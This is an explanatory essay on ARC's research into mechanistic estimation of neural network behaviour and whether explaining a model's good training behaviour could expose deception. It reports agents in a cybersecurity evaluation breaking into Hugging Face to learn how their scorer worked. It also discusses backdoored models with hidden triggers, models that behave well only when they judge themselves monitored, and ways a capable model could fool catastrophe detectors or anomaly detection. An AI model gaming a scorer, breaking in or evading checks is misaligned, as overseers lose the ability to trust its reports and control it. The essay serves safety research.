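Winer bases the general worry on program obfuscation. He writes that most cryptographers believe in a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation. The standard definition requires only that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs of the same size that always give the same outputs. Winer describes it more strongly, as hiding everything about a program except its inputs and outputs. Even the standard version is a serious obstacle to any method that has to work on every possible set of weights.

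Keeping a record can be much easier than recovering it later, as with the list of non-squares. For example, a computer makes an RSA encryption key by multiplying two large primes, and anyone who watched it choose the primes already knows the factors.

Winer suggests that an explaining algorithm could similarly record each new fact in the advice as the network learns it. Suppose a model learns that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but damage the ozone layer, and nobody else knows this. If the model planned to use these chemicals to cause harm, an estimator with the same fact in its advice could account for the plan. Winer thinks that extracting all such facts from the finished model would be infeasible, but that collecting them during training is probably possible.

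Watching a model train can reveal only what the training process contains. ARC mentions a model that acts catastrophically if it encounters the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge. Training such a model would not require anyone to know the factors. An observer might see the network acquire a test for whether two numbers multiply to RSA-2048, but would not learn which numbers pass. Seeing the test may be enough, since ARC wants to train the behaviour away without factoring the number.

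A record of training isn't automatically usable advice either. Winer points out that AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, has a very short complete description: the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. But an estimator given this description would have to repeat the training to use it, which would take far too long. Winer suggests that good advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. He concedes that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial case of turning structure into advice, and says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

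### What an average error can hide

Even if E exists, someone can write it, and it runs fast enough, the matching sampling principle limits only G's average error. A network could fail badly in rare contexts without affecting that average much.

Suppose the network outputs 1 when it fails and 0 otherwise. It fails on one input in 1,000 in ordinary contexts, but on every input in one context in a billion. If ε² is 10⁻⁴, G can run for about as long as 10,000 runs take.

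The variance in an ordinary context is about 10⁻³. In the rare contexts it is zero, because the output never varies. The average variance is therefore about 10⁻³, and the bound allows an average squared error of

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷.

Now suppose G returns 0.001 in every context. It is right in the ordinary ones. In the rare ones the true value is 1, so the squared error is also about 1, but these contexts make up only a billionth of the total. They add

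10⁻⁹ × 1 = 10⁻⁹

to the average, a hundredth of what the bound allows. G could miss the rare contexts entirely and still satisfy the principle.

Ordinary sampling in one of the rare contexts would avoid this mistake, since every run there fails. The principle allows G to be completely wrong in exactly the contexts where sampling would be perfect, as long as G is accurate enough elsewhere to compensate. Running the network would not correct G either, because a mechanistic estimator does not extrapolate from 10,000 observed failures to the remaining inputs. It needs π to contain an explanation of why those inputs would also fail, and the bound does not require π to contain one.

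If the tolerance were small enough that ε² fell below about 10⁻⁶, G could not miss the rare contexts and still meet the bound. But G would then need more time for each context than a million runs take, and it could still miss even rarer contexts.

The bound still excludes some failures. With ε² at 10⁻⁴, G can be wrong by 0.5 or more in at most about one context in 2.5 million. ARC also expects its algorithms to perform substantially better on trained networks than the worst-case bounds it can prove, but this does not follow from the principle.

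Averaging over random seeds leaves a similar gap. Suppose one training run in 20 produces a network that fails 0.002 of the time when G estimates 0.001, and G is exactly right about the other 19. The squared error in the bad run is 10⁻⁶, which adds 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the average and is again within the bound. A developer who trains one large model would not know whether G had underestimated its failure rate.

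## How far have methods for explaining networks come?

Researchers at ARC have built several estimators that meet the standard set by the matching sampling principle, but nearly all of them work only when the parameters are random. In those cases the estimator needs no explanation string, because random parameters contain no learned structure to point out.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so random networks are the base case. The inductive step would update the estimator's advice after each step of training, and ARC expects this to be much harder.

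### Half-spaces, formulas and permanents

ARC began with a problem about half-spaces. The half-space of a vector v contains every x whose dot product with v is not negative. Given k random vectors in n dimensions, the problem is to estimate what fraction of all directions lie in all k half-spaces. This fraction is also the probability that all k units of a one-layer network are active at once.

Each half-space contains half of all directions, and random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a first guess for the fraction of directions shared by all k half-spaces is 2⁻ᵏ. But the vectors are never exactly perpendicular. If two of them are 80° apart, their half-spaces share 100/360, or 27.8%, of all directions instead of 25%. A good estimator has to account for many such small deviations.

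ARC's algorithm adds the half-spaces one at a time. It keeps a polynomial that approximates a function that is 1 at points inside all the half-spaces added so far and 0 elsewhere. To add another half-space, it multiplies the polynomial by that half-space's 0-or-1 function, then replaces the product with the closest polynomial of limited degree. After the last half-space, it calculates the polynomial's average exactly. The degree limit d is the largest whole number for which nᵈ is no more than the number of samples the algorithm is being compared against. With n = 100 and 10,000 samples, the polynomials are quadratic.

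Each replacement discards information. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* explains how to choose what to keep. The remaining half-spaces are drawn at random from a known distribution, so one can calculate in advance which features of the polynomial are likely to affect the final average. This would not work if a learning algorithm had chosen the vectors, and in 2025 ARC had no solution for that case.

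The same approach estimates what fraction of assignments satisfy a random 3SAT formula. For half-spaces and 3SAT, ARC reports that its estimates match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors. Unlike the witnesses of Feige, Kim and Ofek, these estimates do not certify that a formula is unsatisfiable.

ARC has had less success with permanents. The permanent of an n × n matrix is a sum of n! products, each of which takes one entry from every row and every column. If each entry is 1 or −1 at random, the products are uncorrelated, and an estimator can guess that their average is zero. At n = 10 there are 3,628,800 products, so this guess has an expected squared error of about 1/3,600,000, compared with about 1/10,000 for averaging 10,000 randomly chosen products. ARC listed this problem among its solved cases in 2025 but now calls it trivial. For random matrices of 0s and 1s, where the products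 don't cancel, ARC's algorithm still does worse than sampling.

### One layer by hand

Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are simple layered networks of the kind that Dunbar and Aaronson studied. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates the average output of an MLP with random weights when its inputs follow a bell curve. The algorithm uses the weights of one particular network, whereas Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem describes average behavior over all random networks.

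The method, cumulant propagation, summarises how the activations at each layer are distributed and calculates each layer's summary from the previous layer's, without running the network on any input.

The summaries consist of cumulants. A variable's first cumulant is its mean and its second is its variance. Two variables also have a joint second-order cumulant, their covariance, which satisfies

E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y),

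where κ denotes a cumulant. For more variables, the average of the product is a similar sum over every way of dividing the variables into groups. If the variables jointly follow a bell curve, all cumulants of third and higher order are zero, so these cumulants measure departures from that shape.

For example, a layer might have two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If two of its units compute the totals z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, both totals have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6.

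ReLU then replaces negative totals with 0. Each output now has a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. The covariance of the two outputs is a series in powers of 0.6:

0.6/4 + 0.6²/(4π) + 0.6⁴/(48π) + … ≈ 0.150 + 0.029 + 0.001 + … ≈ 0.180.

Now suppose a unit in the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.180 = 0.322. If it followed a bell curve, its average after ReLU would be √0.322 × 0.399, or about 0.227.

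The true average is 0.178. The estimate is too high because z₁ and z₂ are both negative about 35% of the time, which makes the new total exactly 0, and a total that followed a bell curve would almost never be exactly 0. The total's third cumulant is zero by symmetry, but correcting for the fourth lowers the estimate to 0.206. In a wide network, each total combines hundreds of outputs, so its distribution is usually much closer to a bell curve and estimates from low-order cumulants are more accurate.

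Wu and colleagues also had to solve a problem with the series for the covariance. With 256 units per layer, the covariance between two different units is typically around 1/16, and its powers shrink quickly. But a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, and if that is 1, its powers don't shrink. Stopping after two terms would then give 0.330 instead of 0.341, and making the network wider would not reduce the error. Wu and colleagues therefore separately treat cumulants in which a unit appears more than once. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error no longer fell as the width grew.

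### How well it works on random networks

Wu and colleagues' algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K, and its squared error falls like 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. They prove that, for polynomial activation functions and any fixed depth, the best version of the algorithm reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling.

ARC tested the method on ReLU networks 256 units wide, comparing it with sampling by the number of arithmetic operations. The best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The algorithms also often did worse than sampling on running time, which ARC attributes to not having optimised them for hardware.

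The result most relevant to safety is about rare events. Wu and colleagues took networks with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a unit's total exceeds 3, so that the average output is the probability that it does. They ran the algorithm with K = 3, which took about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. The relative error was under 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, which is 100 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

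At that probability, 5,695 random runs would usually not produce the event at all, and the typical relative error of sampling would be about 1,000%. Guessing zero would be better, with an error of 100%. Sampling would need about six million runs to reduce the error to 30%. The algorithm kept beating sampling and the other methods tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

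These figures apply to random networks, inputs drawn from a known bell curve, and an event defined by one unit crossing a threshold. The 30% is a typical error across many networks with similar probabilities, so the error for any one network could be larger.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network with eight units per layer to imitate a random one with 16. The training followed the gradient of the estimated error instead of the error on sampled inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and the trained network's weights stop being random as soon as training begins.

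### A contest open to any method

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge to look for better algorithms for random networks. Contestants estimate the average activations in a network's last layer within a fixed budget of operations. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

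The warm-up networks in the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge had eight layers. Phase 1 raised this to 32 and kept the width at 256 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). For example, the program in skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026) runs each network on a fixed, carefully spaced set of inputs. Its public score was 4.2 times better than that of ordinary random sampling.

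*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is a participant's unofficial summary of the contestants' reports, written with help from a language model. It suggests that the mechanistic methods were still far behind sampling. One team found a way to keep some fourth-order information using little compute, which cut the error of Wu and colleagues' third-order method by 77%. The improved method's error was still about eight times that of well-spaced sampling on the same networks.

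jamesrahenry also measured the depth at which plain random sampling overtakes a basic analytic method. It was less than 24 layers at width 64 but at least 48 at width 1,024. At the width and depth used in Phase 1, the two were about even.

For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep so that cumulant methods would be more competitive. Entries close on 17 October 2026, and neither phase appears to have official final results yet. Phase 1 doesn't refute ARC's expectation, since contestants may not have found the best algorithm in one summer. But so far the evidence for mechanistic methods comes from wide, shallow networks.

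### Networks that have learned something

ARC has made partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which the first layer of weights stays random and only the second is trained. Cumulant propagation is not expected to work here because the method drops high-order cumulants, and training can produce second-layer weights that make those cumulants the largest.

ARC instead approximates the network, up to its final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. The advice π lists the polynomial's coefficients. π has room for all the coefficients the estimator needs, as long as the estimator is competing with fewer samples than there are hidden units. ARC believes an explaining algorithm could learn the coefficients during training.

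The estimator then has to calculate the output's cumulants from these coefficients, which involves an infinite sum. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force can approximate the sum quickly enough. When ARC described this work in 2025, it was still looking for an efficient method for hidden layers that are merely large.

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, in which every layer is trained. ARC has focused most on those that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. In ARC's sense, explaining such a network means producing a good mechanistic estimate of its accuracy.

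The smallest of these has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it has to pick the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 attempts. The difference between its two output scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with positive coefficients that depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions the sign of the difference is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ agree to within about one part in 2,048, so the network fails only in slivers beside the line x₀ = x₁. These slivers contain about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 12,900, of all inputs, which is close to the measured error rate.

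ARC also measures how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. The explanation of this network relies on about 40 bits' worth of checks that could have come out differently, such as the signs of the parameters and the near-equality of a₀ and a₁. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of selection that training applied to the parameters, and considers the network fully understood.

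The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking each region separately would take too many steps, so ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number. The resulting estimate is about as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes it "more-or-less" understands the network.

ARC has not been able to explain a trained network with 432 parameters that takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. It worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden units do. One of them stores the largest positive number that came before the latest input. ARC used these findings to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden units and an accuracy of 99%. But most of the trained network's other units have denser connections, and ARC could not match them to units in its own design. It has no mechanistic estimate of the trained network's accuracy that competes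 with sampling. ARC says that finding one would be a major research breakthrough, and has posed the problem as an open challenge.

ARC's researchers found these explanations by studying finished weights, without a record of training, so the failure at 432 parameters does not directly test the train-and-explain version of the matching sampling principle. It does suggest that analysis by hand will not scale to a model with a trillion parameters, which is over two billion times larger.

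ARC's general algorithms work on untrained networks, but its explanations of trained networks cover only individual cases. This gap is the subject of Winer's admission that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into advice. His post was still the newest on ARC's blog in late September 2026.

One proposal for closing the gap is to have the advice describe a more structured distribution, from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. An estimator could then treat the trained network as a random network of a more complicated kind. ARC doubts that this works exactly as stated. If a network's first step were to scramble its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, an estimator might need a description of the scrambled weights instead of the original ones.

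### Proofs instead of estimates

Other researchers have tried to turn explanations of trained networks into formal proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how a program called a verifier uses a network's weights and an explanation to calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. A poor explanation may make the bound too low to be useful, but it cannot make the bound false. ARC's estimators lack this guarantee because they may rely on advice that nobody can check.

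The simplest way to prove a network's exact accuracy is to run it on every possible input, but this soon takes too much computation as inputs get longer. A network that reads four symbols from an alphabet of 64 has about 17 million possible inputs, whereas one that reads 20 has about 10³⁶. A shorter proof has to use facts about how the network works to cover many inputs at once.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested several proof strategies on 151 small transformers. It measured the length of each proof by the computation needed to check it, and the tightness of its bound by the ratio of guaranteed to true accuracy. Shorter proofs gave looser bounds. Proofs that used less understanding of the network also tended to be longer, though the paper calls this correlation only suggestive.

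Proofs about networks are difficult partly because they must allow for the worst case wherever the explanation is incomplete. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points in the part of a network that researchers understand, and they can prove only that the rest changes the lead by at most 6. They then can't prove that the right answer wins, even if the actual change is never more than 1. A heuristic estimator could be built on the assumption that many small unexplained effects mostly cancel, which may give a much better estimate but no guarantee.

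### Inputs from the real world

All of ARC's successful estimators assume that inputs come from a distribution with a simple mathematical description. A deployed model's inputs are closer to "whatever people will ask it", a distribution that developers know only through examples. Winer lists handling such distributions as a separate unsolved problem, to which ARC has given very little concrete thought.

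He is willing to let an estimator learn about the data from samples, though ARC refuses to let it learn about the model that way. Deduction cannot reveal how often people ask for help with homework or for relationship advice. He thinks sampling the data is acceptable because training has optimised the model's parameters to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, but nothing has optimised the process that generates the data in this way.

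His simplest example is a single input x that follows a bell curve with a known variance but an unknown mean. One can estimate the mean from samples and then deduce the model's average output over that curve. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and the model fails whenever x exceeds 3, which has a probability of 0.00135. With 1,000 samples, counting failures gives a typical relative error of about 86%. Estimating the mean from the same samples and then calculating the probability from the curve gives an error of about 10%.

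The improvement depends on x following a bell curve. If extreme inputs were more common than the curve predicts, the calculation could be badly wrong even with unlimited samples. Winer recognises that the method needs a prior assumption about the distribution, and suggests richer ones, such as the output of a generative model with random parameters. His reason for trusting samples is also weaker when some users deliberately look for inputs that make the model misbehave, because those inputs do come from a process optimising against it.

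## Would an explanation of good behaviour show whether a model is deceptive?

Suppose researchers could fully explain why any trained network has low loss. Whether that explanation would expose a deceptive model depends on whether the deception contributes to the low loss.

### Two models with the same training record

Two hypothetical models answer questions about documents. The honest model always answers as truthfully as it can. The trigger model is a copy of the honest model plus a date check. It gives harmful answers about any document dated 2032 or later, and otherwise gives the honest model's answer. No training document has such a date, so the two models give the same answers throughout training and have exactly the same loss. Hilton uses the same year to illustrate deceptive alignment, with a model that behaves normally until it detects that 2032 has arrived.

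If Gowers's principle applies to trained networks, it applies to both models. Low loss would be as great a coincidence in one as in the other, so both have explanations, and the explanations may be nearly identical. The trigger model's output is

(1 − g)h + gb,

where h is the honest answer, b is the harmful one, and g is 1 if the date is 2032 or later and 0 otherwise. On every training document g is 0, so the output is h. An explanation of the loss has to include the fact that g is 0, but it can leave out b altogether. It would reveal a switch that training never flips, without revealing what the switch does. A large network probably has many such switches, most of them harmless.

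ARC wants to go beyond explaining the training loss and record all the structure a network has learned, which would include whatever produces b. But the matching sampling principle limits only an average error, so an estimator can satisfy it while missing sufficiently rare contexts.

Ordinary training would be unlikely to produce this model. While g is 0, b has no effect on the loss, so gradient descent never adjusts it. More likely, someone would have planted a trigger like this.

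### A model that infers it is in training

Now replace the date check with a calculation. The strategic model estimates the probability p that somebody will check its answer. It gains 1 point from a harmful answer that nobody checks and loses 10 points if somebody does. A harmful answer is therefore worth

(1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p

points on average, compared with 0 for an honest one. It pays only if p is below 1/11, or about 9%. During training the signs of supervision are plain and p never falls below 60%, so the model always answers honestly. Its answers and its loss are again the same as the honest model's.

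This time the potential for deception is part of the reason for the low loss. The model gives honest answers only because it calculates that they are the better choice. A complete explanation must therefore cover how the model finds the true answer, how it estimates p, and how that estimate leads it to give that answer.

Detecting deception is the best case for ARC's approach. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that someone who understands mechanistically why a model does well in training can predict when it will do worse on different inputs. One of his examples is a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. If the explanation of the strategic model contains the formula 1 − 11p, an estimator can set p to 5% and find that a harmful answer is now worth 0.45 points, even if nobody has seen the model give one.

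But a cruder explanation would account for the training loss equally well. It could state that p is always at least 60% in training and that the model never gains from a harmful answer when p is above 50%. Those two facts imply every training answer, but they don't imply that the model turns harmful when p is below 9%, or that it ever does. To predict the change, the explanation has to preserve the formula, including how it behaves at values of p that never occurred in training.

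An explanation might also stop before it reaches the calculation. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who raised the problem about apples and the Moon, worried that an explanation might treat "the model behaves nicely when asked" as a brute fact learned from data, much like "Obama" following "Barack". Christiano answered in 2026 that explanations should assume only the simplest possible facts about the data. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a good explanation should derive it from something simpler. This standard is reasonable, but ARC has not yet tested it on a network trained on real-world data.

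Ordinary tests can't distinguish the strategic model from the honest one if the strategic model can detect when it is being tested, because both would pass every time.

Current models can evidently reason about the tests they are taking. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This was not deceptive alignment, because the agents were not putting on good behaviour for the testers, but the strategic model needs the same ability to work out how somebody will judge its answers.

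Christiano goes further and writes that AI systems are already fully aware of being under evaluation, though he gives no measurements. He also points out that a model whose goal was to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned. If training accidentally produced such a model, its test results might improve.

### Does a guarantee have to mention motives?

Deceptive behaviour can be defined in terms of a model's inputs and outputs. For example, a program could give a model the same request with and without signs of monitoring, and output 1 if the unmonitored answer is harmful and the monitored one is not. Such a program might be hard to write well, but it would not need to refer to anything inside the model.

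Deceptive motives are harder to define. The strategic model has a clear motive only because the example gives it a formula with points for harmful answers. A trained network has no variable labelled p, and researchers have no agreed formal definition of such an aim in a network. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), Christiano was reluctant to rely on words such as "knowledge" and "intent" while they remain so vague. He feared people would use them to define away awkward failures that would still be disasters, such as an AI disempowering humanity without "knowing" it was doing so.

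A guarantee only limits how often a model misbehaves, so it does not require a definition of motives. A model with a terrible aim could stay within that limit if it almost never acted on the aim.

Christiano takes much the same view in a reply to a question about chess programs. An estimator of the kind ARC wants would never report that a program is not "trying" to win. But its estimate of the program's chance of winning would be lower in games where the program was not trying, because the explanation would include how trying leads to winning. Similarly, the estimator could be used to estimate the chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong. He expects that estimate to spike when a model begins trying to take over.

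The estimate would not spike if the investigation would find nothing. Christiano suggests asking instead what people would find if they shut down every AI system and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks reliable answers to questions like that would provide most of what ARC wants, but concedes this is "still far from bulletproof", because a sufficiently capable model might leave no evidence that people would recognise. In that case, he wants to refer not just to people's observations but to their causes, such as whether a diamond is really in a vault. He has some ideas about how to do this but no complete account.

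So a guarantee doesn't need to refer to the model's motives if harmful behaviour differs observably from harmless behaviour. Otherwise, it has to refer to how the model produced the behaviour. ARC has a plan for each situation.

### Estimating how often a detector fires

The first plan starts with a catastrophe detector, a program C that reads a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. ARC suggests building one from many copies of an existing model that investigate each output at length. This may be too slow to use on every output in deployment, so the developer estimates the probability that C would return 1. One process searches for kinds of input that make this probability high, while another trains the model to lower it.

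Sampling often misses rare failures. If a model fails once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 test runs have a 90% chance of showing no failure, but a billion uses in deployment would produce about 10,000. An estimator that used the model's structure could do better. In ARC's example, it would multiply the probabilities of three independent one-in-a-million conditions to get 10⁻¹⁸. Hilton worries that rare failures can become much more common when the inputs change.

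This method could detect the trigger model. If the search included documents dated 2032, the estimated probability of harm would rise sharply, and training could then remove the behaviour. The method might also detect the strategic model if the search found inputs that made p small.

The multiplication depends on independence, however, and sometimes the relevant facts are about the world and not about the model. In his post on low probability estimation, Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If they are independent, all three occur together with a probability of

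(2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹².

But suppose one in 20 of the extremely unkind prompts also has the other two properties. The probability is then 1 in 100,000, over a million times higher, but 10,000 samples would still usually contain no prompt with all three properties.

According to Matolcsi, ARC thinks an estimator should detect this correlation if the model's weights encode it, but doesn't need information that the model lacks. Matolcsi finds that reasonable but doubts that the resulting estimates would be useful forecasts. A model may have no information about how often people will accidentally trigger a malfunction. A scheming model is more likely to have an estimate of when its opportunity will come, but extracting that estimate is no easier than extracting anything else the model hides.

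For this reason, a developer could try to reduce the estimate but could not treat it as the true probability of a catastrophe. Matolcsi thinks doing so could be a promising way to improve training, but it would not justify a bound on the failure rate in deployment.

Even as a training signal, the estimate could miss a well-chosen trigger, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048. A random 1,024-bit number has about a 10⁻³⁰⁸ chance of being one of the two factors. If the search used ordinary random inputs, even a perfect estimate of the catastrophe's probability would be about that small, and Matolcsi expects such a signal to be lost in the noise of training. ARC's answer is to allow distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from. Someone could describe "two primes whose product is RSA-2048" without knowing them, and ask how the model would behave if it saw them. Matolcsi knew of no worked-out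 method for this.

If the model is more capable than the detector C, it may be able to produce catastrophic outputs that C accepts. Suppose one output in 10,000 is catastrophic and C catches only one in 1,000 of these. C then returns 1 for one output in 10 million. Even an exact estimate of this rate would understate the danger by a factor of 1,000. Training the model to reduce the rate could make it safer, but it could also make it better at producing catastrophic outputs that C accepts.

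It is also unclear what C should detect. One commenter on ARC's no-coincidence conjecture objected that extrapolating a network's activations is not the hard part. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argued that whether an action serves somebody's intentions depends on their purpose, the circumstances and the effects on other people. None of these are in the model's weights, so even a complete explanation of the model's computation would not show which differences matter.

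This objection is stronger for subtle manipulation than for a coup, which almost everybody would recognise as a catastrophe. The commenter accepts that mechanistic explanations could help with specific prohibitions, such as a ban on reading certain data. Winer concedes that ARC has recently spent very little time on what a model should be aligned to, which he calls the most neglected part of its agenda. He thinks it is a real technical problem to distinguish making the world good from making the user think it is good.

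### Detecting a change of mechanism

ARC's second plan, mechanistic anomaly detection, is meant for cases where a model could fool the detector. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates it with a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. (ELK, or "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) In all the training examples, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. Researchers find an explanation for why the model predicts this, perhaps that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms.

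Now suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a perfect fake between two frames of video. The predicted images stay the same, but the explanation no longer accounts for them, because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. The method should therefore flag this case.

More generally, ARC takes a number f(x) that depends on the model's output for an input x. In training, f varies around an average, and the explanation identifies the sources of that variation. For a new input, ARC asks how much of the difference between f(x) and that average comes from the same sources.

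An explanation of a model's good behaviour could expose deception by showing when an output has an unusual cause. Suppose a model's temperature forecasts average 15°C in training and vary only because its beliefs about the weather vary. One day in deployment, it internally predicts 20°C but reports 30°C to serve some other aim. The report is 15 degrees above average. Five of those degrees come from the model's belief about the weather, as usual, but the other ten come from a decision to mislead, which never affected a forecast in training. A method that looked only for unusual outputs could miss the deception, because a report of 30°C may be normal.

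If the method works, the developer can shut the model down and retrain it on the flagged case. ARC admits that this would not be enough if even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody could tell what the right output was.

ARC hopes to combine this method with the catastrophe detector. Let A(x) be 1 if C accepts the output for an unusual reason, and 0 otherwise. The developer trains the model to reduce the average of the larger of C and A. The model can then no longer improve its score by fooling C, if C is robust enough that fooling it takes deliberate effort and A flags that effort as unusual.

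### What counts as the usual reason?

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi worries most that nobody knows what the planned algorithms could look like. He also raises a more specific doubt, that a schemer may behave well in training and later betray its developers for the same reason, which is to gain power in the long run.

Whether the strategic model's betrayal counts as an anomaly depends on how its usual mechanism is described. If the mechanism is "calculate 1 − 11p and give whichever answer scores higher", the betrayal uses the same mechanism, but if it is "answer honestly because p is high", the betrayal is an anomaly. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu, who developed the method with Christiano, discussed a similar case, in which an AI keeps checking whether it can get away with harm and, in training, always finds that it can't.

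A narrow description of the usual mechanism would catch the strategic model, but it would also flag harmless new behaviour. Matolcsi imagines an AI that guards the diamond against a swarm of tiny robots by building a swarm of its own. The AI is honestly protecting the diamond, but nothing like this happened in training. He says ARC's researchers agreed that the method would probably flag a case this outlandish. They disagreed about milder cases, and he feared false alarms whenever a robber used a slightly different drill. To use invented figures, if a model handled a million requests a day and 1% were new in some harmless way, a method that flags novelty would raise 10,000 false alarms a day, and a single betrayal would be hard to find among them.

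The training data could also contain small acts of subversion that nobody noticed. The explanation of normal behaviour would then include them, so a larger act of subversion might not look new.

ARC has proposed distinguishing tampering from harmless novelty by removing some of an AI's actions and treating any resulting disagreement between sensors as a sign of tampering. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault watched by two cameras. If the AI fakes both cameras' pictures, removing half of its actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and the other showing an empty vault. If the AI guards the diamond honestly, removing half of its actions should at worst let a robber take the diamond, and both cameras would then show an empty vault.

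Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but sees several ways for it to fail. An AI could hire people to do the tampering, and half of a plan to hire people may achieve nothing. An honest AI might be defending both cameras against a robber trying to fake the pictures. Removing half its actions would then leave one camera's pictures faked and the other's intact, and the method would wrongly flag the AI. He reports that ARC had no solution to this second problem.

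ARC also studies an easier version of the task, called safe distillation, in which "anomaly" has a clear meaning. Developers train a fast model to give the same answers as a slower model they trust. An anomaly is any case in which the two models' answers would differ. The task is to detect these cases without running the slower model.

Matolcsi doubts that even this is feasible. The trusted model might choose chess moves by searching every possible continuation, while the fast one is a neural network that recognises good positions. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching parts of the exhaustive search to activations in the network.

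### Can an algorithm tell two mechanisms apart?

Even with a good definition of a mechanism, there might be no efficient way to tell which mechanism was at work in a particular case. Christiano's closest example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, one picks a number a below n and checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every a. So do rare composite numbers called Carmichael numbers, but for a different reason. The smallest, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, always passes because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor, all divide 560.

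Below a million there are 78,498 primes but only 43 Carmichael numbers, so a random number that passes the Fermat test for every base a is almost certainly prime. But someone who searches for multiples of 3 greater than 3 that pass will find only Carmichael numbers. Similarly, good-looking camera images may nearly always mean that all is well, but they may no longer be good evidence if an AI searches for plans that produce such images and also meet some condition that honest plans rarely meet.

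In this case, efficient tests can tell the two mechanisms apart. One stronger test checks for unexpected square roots of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves remainder 67, and 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, which leaves remainder 1. If 561 were prime, only numbers that leave remainder 1 or 560 could have a square that leaves remainder 1, so 561 is composite.

People knew the Fermat primality test long before they found stronger tests, and Christiano saw no automatic way to get from it to the stronger ones. Similarly, a network might learn to predict good-looking images even if nobody could train a detector for the fakes. He pointed out that if no efficient detector exists, interpretability research can't supply one.

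In 2022 he gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetectable tampering. He didn't know of any function with two clearly distinct mechanisms that all known efficient algorithms fail to tell apart.

The Jacobi symbol may be such a function. When N is a product of two secret primes, a number can have the symbol +1 because it is a square modulo both primes or because it is a square modulo neither. It is easy to produce a training set of squares, for which the first reason always applies. Under the quadratic residuosity assumption, no efficient algorithm without the primes can tell whether a new number has the symbol +1 for the same reason. But the usual calculation of the symbol doesn't use the primes, so one could argue that it involves only one mechanism. Without a definition of "mechanism",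 it is unclear whether this is a counterexample.

Winer wrote in 2026 that nobody had turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He could not describe how the method would work and did not think anyone else at ARC could, though many of his colleagues remained optimistic. *MAD Agenda*, an undated plan on awestover's website, promises concrete conjectures whose proof or refutation would be progress towards the method. This is more modest than stating the whole hope as one conjecture, so it does not necessarily contradict Winer.

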